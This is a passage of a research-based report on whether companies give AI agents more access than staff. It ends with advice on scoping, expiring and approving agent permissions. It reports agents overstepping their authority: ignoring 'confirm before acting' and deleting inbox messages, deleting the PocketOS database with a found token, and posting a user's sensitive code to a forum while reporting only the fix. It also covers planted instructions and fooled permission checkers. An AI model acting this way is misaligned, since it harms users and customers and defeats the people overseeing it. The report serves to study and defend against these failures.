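An experiment on the report's question could keep most of this design. Each person would assign a delegate either easy puzzles that paid a little or hard ones that paid a lot, and a stranger would lose money after a wrong answer. If people picked harder puzzles for a machine than for an equally accurate human, delegating to the machine would be making them take bigger risks. Requiring them to repay the stranger would then test for moral hazard.

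### Evidence that delegation makes people fairer or more careful

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several contrary findings. In these experiments, people who acted through programmed agents bargained more fairly and reached shared goals more often, though the gains were unequal.

Some of this research uses the collective-risk dilemma, in which each member of a group can pay into a common fund. If the fund misses its target, everyone may lose the money they kept. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, found that people could write programs that solved the dilemma, though not precisely.

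Planning may be part of the reason. To program an agent for such a game, you have to decide, before anyone has annoyed you, what it should do if others pay too little. You can set a dial between accuracy and profit without that kind of planning. A manager who writes detailed rules for an agent may therefore end up more careful than one who does the job in a hurry, but we can't infer much from this about a manager who only sets a goal.

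More recent results are mixed, even within one project. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes early findings from Terrucha and Köbis, who are studying four games with several kinds of AI agent. Delegating made people more generous in the dictator game, the opposite of what Tontrup and Sprigman found, but less cooperative in the other three. People were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money. The two dictator games differed in several ways, including how much control people had over the AI, and it isn't yet clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

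In the balloon task, a direct measure of risk-taking, each pump of an on-screen balloon adds to your winnings, but the balloon bursts at a random point and you then lose what it had earned. *The robot made me do it* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2020) had people do this alone, beside a silent robot, or beside a robot that urged them to take risks. People pumped more when the robot urged them on, but the silent robot made no difference. An AI agent that tells its user that broader access is safe might have a similar effect, but the robot in this experiment only encouraged people, who still did the pumping themselves.

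In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested 55 students on a balloon-pumping task. On balloons that didn't burst, the students averaged 17.0 pumps when they pressed a key for each pump and 14.8 when the computer pumped until they stopped it, so they took less risk with the machine. Chen and Zhang attribute this to a weaker feeling of control, but timing could also explain it. The computer pumped about three times a second, and anyone who hesitated got extra pumps they hadn't chosen, so it made sense to stop it early. An operator who watches an agent work might do the same, but one who leaves it running overnight can't.

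In another of their experiments, a warning sometimes flashed when the balloon was about half full. Students averaged 37.4 pumps when they knew the warning appeared 80 percent of the time, and 32.5 when it appeared 20 percent of the time. The extra pumping resembles risk compensation, but the number of burst balloons didn't rise significantly. Students who saw a warning at the halfway point also learned there was plenty of room left, so it was reasonable to keep pumping. In both experiments the students could lose only their own winnings, so neither tests for moral hazard.

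Respondents in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey about household tasks, said they wanted to be more involved in riskier tasks, and more involved when a robot helped than when a person did. It is easy to ask for a say in your own home, but a company has to pay for every hour someone spends supervising an agent.

### Who gets the blame

Even an operator that pays nothing for outsiders' losses may fear being blamed for them. It can lose customers or get bad press, and the manager who approved the AI's access can miss a promotion. If people blame the human more when an AI is involved, that fear could make up for some of the caution lost when an AI replaces staff.

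Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate is an AI than when it is another person. About 1,800 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. The difference in responsibility was between 7 and 14 points on a 100-point scale, and it appeared even when participants had to imagine being the human themselves. They seemed to see the AI as less free to act differently. The researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, and the mistakes were fictional, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

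This seems to contradict the leniency that Feier and colleagues reported, but in the puzzle experiment the machine did the work alone, whereas the person at the bank worked alongside the AI and might have caught the error. If both findings hold, a shop employee who confirms each of an agent's steps could attract more blame than a manager who switches on auto-approve and goes home, which would reward the manager for supervising less.

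Vague instructions may also protect people from blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a user whose AI made money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had told it to hack them, people rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had told it only to make money, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74.

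Some of that drop is fair, since asking for money is innocent and asking for a robbery isn't. But a user who hoped for the robbery could give the same innocent instruction. Adding the AI's developer to the story also made people see the user as less of a cause, but it didn't reduce how much they saw the AI as one. An operator could hope to seem less responsible in the same way, by pointing to its vendor.

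People don't always punish someone more when they judge them more harshly. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could spend their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. Participants held the selfish person more responsible when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human, but the punishment did not differ.

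In the earlier model, a failure by the agent cost the operator 1,000, and the operator granted the agent 10 points of access. If blame adds another 500, the operator cuts access to 6.67, the same as it granted staff. But if the operator gives only a broad goal, the cost of blame might fall in the same proportion as the ratings in the hacking story, which fell from 87 to 50. Blame would then cost about 287, and access would rise to about 7.8. Ratings aren't money, so these figures only illustrate how a vague instruction could weaken the restraint that blame puts on the operator.

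Blame restrains an operator only if the operator expects it. The delegators in the puzzle experiment were not quick to use the machine, even though others seemed to judge its failures more leniently. This suggests that people may not be good at predicting such judgements. An operator could just as easily fail to foresee a public backlash.

The blame also has to fall on whoever decides what the machine can access. The human in the bank stories was a team member, not the executive who decided to use an AI. Feier and colleagues mention the worry that people who work with machines will become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for accidents they couldn't control. Uber's safety driver in Tempe had some control, but the investigators faulted the company as well. A company that expects its employee to take most of the blame has less reason to limit what the machine may do.

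## Checking whether agents get more access than staff

Finding out how a company's own managers treat AI agents requires comparing the access an agent has with the access an employee would get for the same work. Experiments with die rolls and charity donations can't measure this. Several surveys have asked companies about agents' access, but most used a different comparison.

### What security leaders report

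Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) asked 205 security and platform leaders at organisations with 500 or more employees how the access they gave AI systems compared with what a human would receive for the same task. Fifty-one percent said AI got slightly more and 19 percent said it got significantly more, a total of 70 percent. A market research firm conducted the interviews by telephone in December 2025.

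Teleport sells access controls, so it benefits when companies worry about this. The answers are also self-reported, and few people could say from memory exactly what an AI system can reach.

The survey's definition of AI was also broad, covering chat tools and software that detects security incidents as well as agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Some of this software has no real human counterpart. A program that looks for break-ins may have to read the logs of every system, which few employees need to do, and giving it that access isn't reckless.

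Teleport also compared organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed with those that applied least privilege. The incident rate was 76 percent in the first group and 17 percent in the second. The gap is far too large to be chance, but both rates almost certainly include suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. Across the whole survey, 35 percent of organisations had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24 percent suspected one, a total of 59 percent. If 70 percent of organisations were in the first group and the rest in the second, the two rates would give an overall rate of about 58 percent. This close match also suggests that Teleport counted any AI system with more access than a human as having too much. If so, the least-privilege group contained only about 60 organisations, of which about ten had confirmed or suspected an incident.

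The link is a correlation, and wide access may not have caused the incidents. People who have just had an incident look harder at what the AI could reach and may decide that it was too much. Organisations that use AI for more of their work would also tend to grant more access and have more incidents, even if the access caused none of them. Teleport suggests a similar explanation for the 84 percent incident rate among financial firms, which is that they are further ahead in using AI. It also found a rate of 72 percent among organisations that felt confident about their AI and 33 percent among the rest, but it does not claim that confidence caused the incidents.

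An agent can't delete records it has no permission to delete, so least privilege must prevent some incidents. But a company that narrows its agents' access shouldn't expect its incident rate to fall from 76 to 17 percent.

### Surveys that used other comparisons

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports an online survey of IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey for the security company Cequence. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October on a larger survey from another security company, Illumio. That survey covered ten markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing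 security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Main result on access | What the question compared agents with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleport | 205 | 70% gave AI more access | A human doing the same task |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 228 | 74% said agents often got more access than necessary | The access the agent needs |
| Mascellino | 202 | 94% were at least somewhat confident that agents didn't have more access than they needed | The access the agent needs |
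| Zorz | 1,100 | 70% let AI take actions that had required human approval a year before | The same organisation a year earlier |

Teleport and Illumio both report a figure of 70 percent, but only Teleport asked about staff. Illumio's figure shows that companies are giving AI more freedom than they used to, which could happen even if every agent still had less access than an employee.

Most people in the Cloud Security Alliance survey thought agents often had too much access, while nearly everyone in the Cequence survey was fairly confident that theirs didn't. The Cequence respondents were probably overconfident. Only 32.7 percent of them gave agents least-privilege access, 47 percent had no reliable list of their agents, and 65 percent had seen agents act outside their intended scope. Seven organisations said a customer or partner was most often the first to tell them about such behaviour.

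Illumio's respondents showed the same overconfidence. While 84 percent said they could see how AI used their data and systems, only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent took.

Staff access isn't a very good benchmark either. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey by the security firm Syskit of 327 people who manage Microsoft 365 at British and American organisations. Forty-one percent of the organisations left some shared file sites open to all staff. Although 83 percent said they knew exactly who could see sensitive data, only 4 percent could give an outside auditor a full list within an hour. Only 43 percent had thoroughly reviewed permissions before introducing AI tools. An agent with the same access as an employee could therefore still have far too much, and it may find a forgotten file faster than the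 employee would.

### Access that nobody removes

Surveys depend on what people know or admit. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports counts from the security company Arrakis, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76 percent of the agents that were still switched on hadn't run for 60 days, and 44 percent hadn't run for 180 days, yet they kept their credentials and connections. Some of them may run only once every three months. But an outsider could have started about a quarter of the dormant agents with a request that the agent had no way to verify.

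This is a lot of standing access, but it doesn't fit moral hazard well, because a dormant agent earns its operator nothing. The operator saves only the small effort of switching it off, and forgetfulness explains this more simply than a decision to leave customers exposed. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it."

The analysis covered only agents, so it can't show whether companies are any better at closing the accounts of people who leave.

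### Why experienced users approve less

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people loosen their control over Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions.

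Over the same range, people also interrupted the agent more often. New users stopped it in about 5 percent of turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), and experienced users in about 9 percent.

Moral hazard is a poor explanation for why people use auto-approve more with practice. If an agent deletes a programmer's files, the programmer bears the same share of the loss in the tenth session as in the 750th. Who bears the loss could help explain why people use auto-approve at all, but it could explain the increase only if experienced users also move on to work that can hurt more outsiders.

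Learned trust is a more likely explanation. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It makes sense to check a tool less when it fails less. Some users may also have been slow to discover that they could change the default setting.

Anthropic suggests that beginners approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Given approval fatigue, the experienced users' approach may well be better supervision. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most interruptions were probably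 not near misses. Watching also works only if the damage takes long enough for someone to react, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Another weakness of the comparison is that it includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keener on auto-approve from the start. To tell whether using the tool made them keener, you would have to follow the same people over time.

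In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by customers' own agents, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. People seem to supervise least closely where mistakes are hardest to spot, although checking every step of a long task is impractical. Claude classified the actions, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in this sample. Anthropic did not compare the agents with employees doing the same jobs, so these findings don't show whether people give agents more freedom than staff.

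### Do people keep deletions for themselves?

If users adjusted their trust to the stakes, they would let an agent look things up but do the deleting themselves. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 73 students, who used a website management system to complete 16 small tasks, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Fifty had an AI assistant that could carry out the tasks. The researchers told half of this group to rely on it as much as possible and let the rest choose.

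| Type of task | Average messages to the assistant per task |
| --- | --- |
| Looking something up | 0.391 |
| Deleting | 0.386 |
| Creating | 0.354 |
| Updating | 0.250 |

The students used the assistant for deletions about as often as for harmless lookups, and the differences between the four types of task weren't statistically significant. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used it. Some students asked for help with many tasks, and others hardly ever did, even when the researchers had told them to.

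Dizon and colleagues rightly call the result on risk inconclusive. They counted messages, and a cautious student might send one message to request a deletion and another to check that the assistant had found the right record. Deleting the wrong post in the experiment would also have hurt nobody. Still, a company can't assume that people will hold back from delegating dangerous operations. Dizon and colleagues recommend making confirmation steps and undo functions at least as strong when the assistant does the work as when the user does.

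People distinguish between tasks when they imagine the consequences for themselves. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents, with each person judging nine. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication than matters of physical or mental health. Many wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final decision. But they were mostly protecting their own health, money and privacy, and a manager who gives an agent other people's records has less reason to be as careful.

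Experience may not correct a user's overconfidence. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a large collection of Reddit posts to list 23 ways agents depart from users' expectations, then asked 73 experienced users about them. The failures these users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Someone who has watched an agent for 700 sessions has therefore learned a lot about its common, visible mistakes but perhaps very little about the worst ones. That would produce risk compensation even in a conscientious user.

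### Counting the agent's permissions

A company can start checking its own agents by matching each one to the employee role that would do its work if the company had no agent. For the online shop's merging agent, that might be a junior data clerk rather than the engineer who set the agent up.

Suppose the clerk has 25 permissions and the agent has those plus 15 more. The 15 extra permissions show whether the company gives agents more access than staff. If the logs show that the agent used 10 of its 40 permissions in the last 90 days, the 30 it didn't use measure how far it is from least privilege.

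The 15 extra permissions and the 30 unused ones overlap. Since the agent used only ten permissions, at least five of the extra ones went unused. Those are the hardest to defend, because neither the clerk nor the agent seems to need them. Counting how many of the clerk's 25 permissions went unused would also help. If the clerk used only eight, the company is careless with everyone, and the agent's 30 unused permissions are weaker evidence of how it treats agents in particular.

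A raw count of permissions gives the right to view a delivery date the same weight as the right to delete a customer's record. A weighted count can correct for this by scoring each permission from 1 to 10 for the harm its misuse could do, then multiplying the score by a factor for how hard that harm would be to reverse. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.2 if staff could reverse the harm in minutes, 0.5 if they would need a backup and might lose some data, and 1 if nobody could reverse it.

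| The agent's extra permissions | Number | Harm | Reversal factor | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| View stock and delivery pages | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Edit product descriptions | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Delete customer records | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Export the customer list | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8.0 |

Two of the 15 permissions account for 13 of the 16.2 points, or 80 percent. Exporting the list scores higher than deleting the records because a backup can restore deleted data, but no one can recall a list that has reached a stranger. The harm score has to include losses to customers. If the manager who wants the agent sets the scores and considers only the shop's losses, the check will overlook harm to customers, as the original decision did.

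Some access won't appear in the agent's list of permissions. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file, so the count should include any credentials the agent can reach. Pogorelec notes that an agent can also pass a task to a second agent with its own credentials and get back results that the first had no permission to produce.

The clerk and an agent with identical permissions can still pose very different risks. The clerk can delete records for about 40 hours a week, and a colleague may have to approve each batch. An agent with standing access can delete them during all 168 hours, possibly thousands of times an hour. It therefore helps to record the hours of access, any limit on the number of actions, and whether somebody must approve them.

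Ninety days is also slightly too short to catch every quarterly job, since July to September has 92 days. Before removing an unused permission, someone should ask whether the agent needs it for a rare task such as the year-end accounts.

### Comparing the work that teams attempt

An agent with modest permissions can still lead a company to attempt riskier work. A company could check for this by comparing teams that adopted agents with teams that didn't, before and after adoption.

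Suppose that work on live systems rises from 20 to 35 percent of tasks in the teams with agents, and from 20 to 25 percent in the others. The first rise is 15 points, but the second suggests that 5 of those would have happened anyway. The estimated effect of the agents is

(35 − 20) − (25 − 20) = 10 percentage points.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without agents. That assumption could fail if, for example, a team adopted an agent because the team was about to move a live database. The company can partly test the assumption by looking at earlier months. If the share of live work was already rising faster in the teams that later got agents, the 10-point estimate is too high.

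Figures from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) show how much the conclusion depends on comparison with the other teams. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and running it, rose from 14 to 21 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. That looks like a move towards riskier work, but there was no comparison group of people working without an agent.

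Part of the rise also comes from a drop in the share of sessions spent fixing broken code, from 33 to 19 percent, which left a larger share for everything else. If operating software had kept the same proportion of the remaining sessions, its share would still have risen to about 17 percent. That accounts for nearly 3 of the 7 points.

A company should therefore track the number of live tasks as well as their percentage. If a team goes from 20 live tasks out of 100 each month to 70 out of 200, its live share rises to 35 percent, as in the example, but it touches live systems three and a half times as often. Somebody who doesn't know which teams have agents should classify the tasks. The company should also check whether agents have taken over live work from the other teams, which would make the gap between the groups look too big.

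A small company will get only a rough answer. If each of the four percentages came from 400 tasks, the 10-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The real margin would be wider because tasks in the same team tend to be alike. With only one team in each group, something unusual about either team could also explain the whole difference.

Even a reliable 10-point effect could come from better tools instead of moral hazard. Splitting the live tasks by who would lose if they failed helps distinguish the two. If moral hazard is the cause, the increase should be larger for work on customers' data than for work on something like the company's own accounts, where the company would bear nearly all the loss. If agents just made live work easier or safer, both kinds should increase.

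### Giving managers the same decision

The most convincing check is the experiment suggested earlier for the online shop, in which managers decide on the same task and only the delegate differs. Half of the requests, chosen at random, name an employee, and the rest name an AI agent with the same past error rate. Each manager approves or refuses the request and then sets the delegate's level of access.

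If 50 percent approve the agent and 40 percent approve the employee, how many answers would it take to be fairly sure that the difference isn't chance? With *p* for the approval rate in one group and *q* for the rate in the other, the usual estimate for each group is

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

The factor 7.85 sets the experiment's chance of detecting a real difference at 80 percent, and its risk of a false alarm if there is none at 5 percent. For 50 and 40 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 answers per group. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the company needs about 390 per group, or 780 in total.

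Smaller differences take many more answers to detect. Distinguishing 45 percent from 40 percent would take about 1,530 answers per group, while distinguishing 60 percent from 40 percent would take fewer than 100. About 26 people per group could be enough in Lin-Greenberg's survey of officers because its largest gap was 55 percentage points.

Few companies have 780 managers who approve access, but each manager could judge several different tasks, some assigned to an employee and some to an agent. Comparing each manager's own answers removes the effect of that manager's general caution. This could help a lot if managers differ as much as the students in Dizon and colleagues' experiment. But managers who see both kinds of request may guess the purpose and try to look consistent.

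Managers may not believe that the agent and the employee make equally many mistakes, so the company should ask them afterwards how likely they thought a failure was. If they expected the agent to do better, their trust in it could explain the gap in access.

Whom the company tests also matters. Security chiefs may be unusually careful because they expect to take the blame. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 of them and says they worry about their own liability. A sales manager who wants the customer list by Monday may be less careful, and if sales managers approve agents, the company should test them.

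Testing for moral hazard requires a third group, which decides whether to approve the same agent after learning that the company must compensate every affected customer in full. Detecting a fall in approval from 50 to 40 percent would again take about 390 answers in each group.

But managers might become just as careful about employees if the company had to pay. Showing that the problem is worse with agents requires a fourth group, in which an employee does the work and the company pays. If compensation lowered approval of agents by 10 points and didn't change approval of employees, detecting the difference would take about 760 answers in each of the four groups, or more than 3,000 in total. Most companies couldn't run an experiment that large, though an industry association could.

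Managers may also be more careful when answering questions in an experiment than they are at work. Comparing their answers with the permissions they have granted would show whether the experiment reflects their real decisions.

### Other reasons for the extra access

Suppose the shop finds that its agent has 15 more permissions than the clerk. Lower stakes for staff and a feeling of shared responsibility could explain this without moral hazard. So could more ordinary causes, several of which the shop can test.

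Shared credentials are a common reason agents get more access than staff. An agent that uses an engineer's account can do everything the engineer can, even if nobody decided that it should. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43 percent of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31 percent let agents run under human users' identities. Poireault reports that in Syskit's survey, 9 percent said they let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it. The shop can give the agent its own account and ask the manager to list the access it needs. If that list is close to the clerk's access, the agent's extra access came from the borrowed account.

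Agents may also get broader access because it is convenient. Staff usually get access through a manager, whereas agents often get it directly from the IT department, faster and with fewer checks, according to AIwire (2025). Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." The shop could make the narrow access setting as quick to choose as the broad one and see whether managers start choosing it.

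Convenience and moral hazard can be hard to separate, though. A manager who skips ten minutes of work on permissions is weighing those minutes against a possible loss, and the work might seem worthwhile if the shop had to pay for the whole loss. Only the comparison that changes who pays can distinguish convenience from moral hazard.

An agent may also do several people's jobs. SailPoint (2025), which sells identity security, says that agents often need several machine identities to reach the data and services they use. Suppose the shop's agent also answers customers' questions, and the person who used to do that had 20 permissions, 10 of which the clerk also had. The two jobs together need 35 permissions, so the agent has only 5 more than the staff it replaces, although it has 15 more than the clerk alone. The combination can still be unsafe, because companies often split a job so that one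 person requests a refund and another approves it. An agent that can do both removes that protection, even if each permission is reasonable on its own.

Finally, the agent may be more reliable than the clerk. In the earlier model, even an operator that paid for every loss would give a more reliable agent more access. The shop can compare their reliability by having each merge the same 5,000 records on a copy of the database. If the clerk gets 20 wrong and the agent gets 5 wrong, the shop has a good reason to give the agent wider access for merging, but not to let it export the customer list.

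## Setting an agent's permissions

It makes sense to set an agent's permissions one job at a time. Suppose the shop's manager now wants an agent to remove old test records, the fake customers and orders that engineers create to check that the website works. The manager can set the agent's permissions for this job in seven steps.

1. State the task narrowly.
2. List the systems the agent needs.
3. Rate each action by the worst loss it could cause other people, and by whether anyone could undo it.
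4. Grant access only for as long as the task lasts.
5. Choose which actions need a person's approval.
6. Test that recovery works.
7. Remove the access.

The order matters because an operator can't list the systems an agent needs for a task as vague as "tidy up our data", and can't sensibly choose which actions need a person before working out what harm those actions could do.

### Saying exactly what the agent may change

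An agent told to "remove the old test records" hasn't been told how old the records must be, which database to look in or whose tests are meant. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such gaps in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 routine jobs, such as restarting services and deleting old files. Each product has a permission checker, a second AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. The checkers approved between 54 and 93 percent of the actions that went beyond the task.

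For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had shown it, so poor judgement wasn't the main reason. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's.

Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and project. Judging the same actions, the checkers approved 67 to 92 percent of the out-of-scope ones without the sentence and 8 to 26 percent with it. With the sentence, they also blocked legitimate work less often. Using stronger models as checkers did not reliably improve the results. When the agents repeated all the jobs with the sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

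The added sentences came from the test's answer key, but a real manager has to think of the rule before writing it down. Naming the target is easier, and when users did so, the agents almost never strayed, even without an added sentence. The shop's manager could write: "Delete the records in the test database that carry the label 'checkout-test' and date from before 1 January 2026. Change nothing else."

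### Why written instructions are not limits

An agent can still ignore a clear instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents exceed their authority. They built 286 tasks and ran each one in 24 set-ups that combined different models and software. They left the forbidden actions technically possible, so that only the agent's reading of its instructions could prevent them. The agent exceeded its authority in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. In one run, a user asked for help with a programming error and let the agent consult a forum. The agent posted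 sensitive code there from the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

Checking whether the agents finished the job would not have caught the overstepping, because they overstepped in 19.1 percent of the runs they completed, almost exactly the overall rate. Longer reasoning made almost no difference (19.3 percent with low effort and 19.1 percent with high). In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious instructions planted in their surroundings (23.5 versus 17.6 percent), so a company that guards only against hackers would miss many of these cases.

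Zhang and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Every task grew out of one of 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and agents probably overstep less often in ordinary jobs. The limit on the agent's authority was also sometimes only implied, which may explain part of the gap between this result and the clean record of the 384 runs. But even a much lower rate would be too high for an agent that could delete every customer's record.

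Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that did not ask. The simulated user always answered and always refused improper requests, which a busy manager may not do.

### Listing the systems and rating the harm

For the test-record job, the agent needs to read and delete records in the test database. It doesn't need the live database, the backups or e-mail. If its credential opens only the test database, it can't reach those other systems even if it misreads an instruction.

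The agent should have its own account. OpenID Foundation (2026) warns that when an agent logs in as a person, every log shows its actions as that person's. After a bad deletion, the shop wouldn't know whether to retrain an engineer or restrict the agent. The list of what the agent can access also has to include any stray password it could find, as in the PocketOS case.

The manager can then rate each action by how much other people could lose if it went wrong and whether anyone could put it right.

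| Worst loss to other people | If staff can undo it | If nobody can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Let the agent do it and keep a log | Let the agent do it, up to a fixed number |
| Large | Use a copy, or a backup that staff have tested | Require a person's approval, or leave it to staff |

Deleting a fake customer belongs in the first box. Sending the real customer list to an outside address belongs in the last.

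An action's rating has to measure the harm it could do to others, not how easily the shop could replace the agent. If an agent causes harm, the shop can shut it down and start another for almost nothing, so a rating based on ease of replacement would make every action look safe. In the earlier model, the operator gave the agent twice as much access as was best for everyone because the operator counted only its own losses.

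### What would a new employee get?

A useful rule is to give an agent the access a new employee would get for the same work. This prevents the most excessive permissions. For example, a sensible company would not give a new clerk the administrator's password and access to the backups just to delete fake customer records.

The rule doesn't account for speed, though. A clerk who deletes one record every ten seconds and notices a mistake after five minutes has deleted 30 records. An agent deleting 500 a second would have deleted 150,000 in that time. Permissions that are safe for the clerk can therefore be dangerous for the agent, so the agent needs a cap on deletions that the clerk doesn't need.

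An AI agent lacks the restraint that fear of the consequences gives staff. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that outsiders can also steer an agent by planting instructions in a document it reads, which is easier than deceiving an employee. Dykstra adds that people tend to say when they're unsure, whereas an AI system can sound equally fluent whether or not it has good grounds. Some agents do stop to ask, but Zhang and colleagues found that they did so before finishing in only 31.8 percent of runs.

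The shop can start the agent with no more access than the clerk has, then limit how many records the agent may delete and what outside material it may read while it holds the credential.

### Access that ends with the task

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes what can happen when a company checks an agent's permissions only once. In its hypothetical example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker later breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's access and approves payments. This triggers no alerts because the logs attribute the activity to a trusted agent.

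In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose permissions that adapt to the risk. They would give agents standing access for routine jobs that do little harm and are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only when it needed it and only until the task ended, and in some cases a person or an outside body would have to approve it first.

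They would also restrict the permissions an agent can pass on. If the shop's agent delegated counting the old records to a second agent, the second agent could read those records but not delete them. If an agent began to behave oddly or its reputation score fell suddenly, software would immediately cancel its credentials and any it had given to other agents.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes this design but reports no test of it. Reputation is probably its weakest part. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a good score by taking only easy jobs. Hundreds of successful small deletions are little evidence of how it would handle a rare, serious problem. Someone also has to decide which tasks are high-stakes. An operator that ignores its customers' losses will rate too many tasks as routine, so the design doesn't remove moral hazard by itself.

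The shop can use the best part of the idea without reputation scores by issuing the agent a credential that expires after an hour. If the job takes longer, the agent stops and somebody has to decide whether to renew the credential.

### Choosing which actions need a person

Requiring a person to approve every step is a much weaker safeguard than it seems, because of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of the coding agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent.

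Most of these requests were probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session that included one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

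The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. People guarding their own files might have checked more carefully. But an employee who approves an agent's work on customers' records is also protecting something that isn't theirs, so the result may still be relevant to operators.

The prompts can be hard to judge. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain anything, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. That study collected 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 of which involved auto-approve. It doesn't include a count of sessions that used auto-approve without damage, so the figure doesn't show how much the setting raises the risk.

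People pay more attention to approval requests that are worth reading. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them before starting work, compared with 3 percent of requests to approve single actions. Users surely rejected some plans for poor quality rather than danger, but the rejections still show that people were reading them.

#### Rules that only say "ask"

Letting people write standing rules doesn't necessarily help. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading bank transactions and buying a lounge pass.

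People who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6 percent of the agent's excessive actions. In a second group, a model let safe-looking actions through and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven excessive actions, but people approved so many that only 53.9 percent were blocked. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40 percent.

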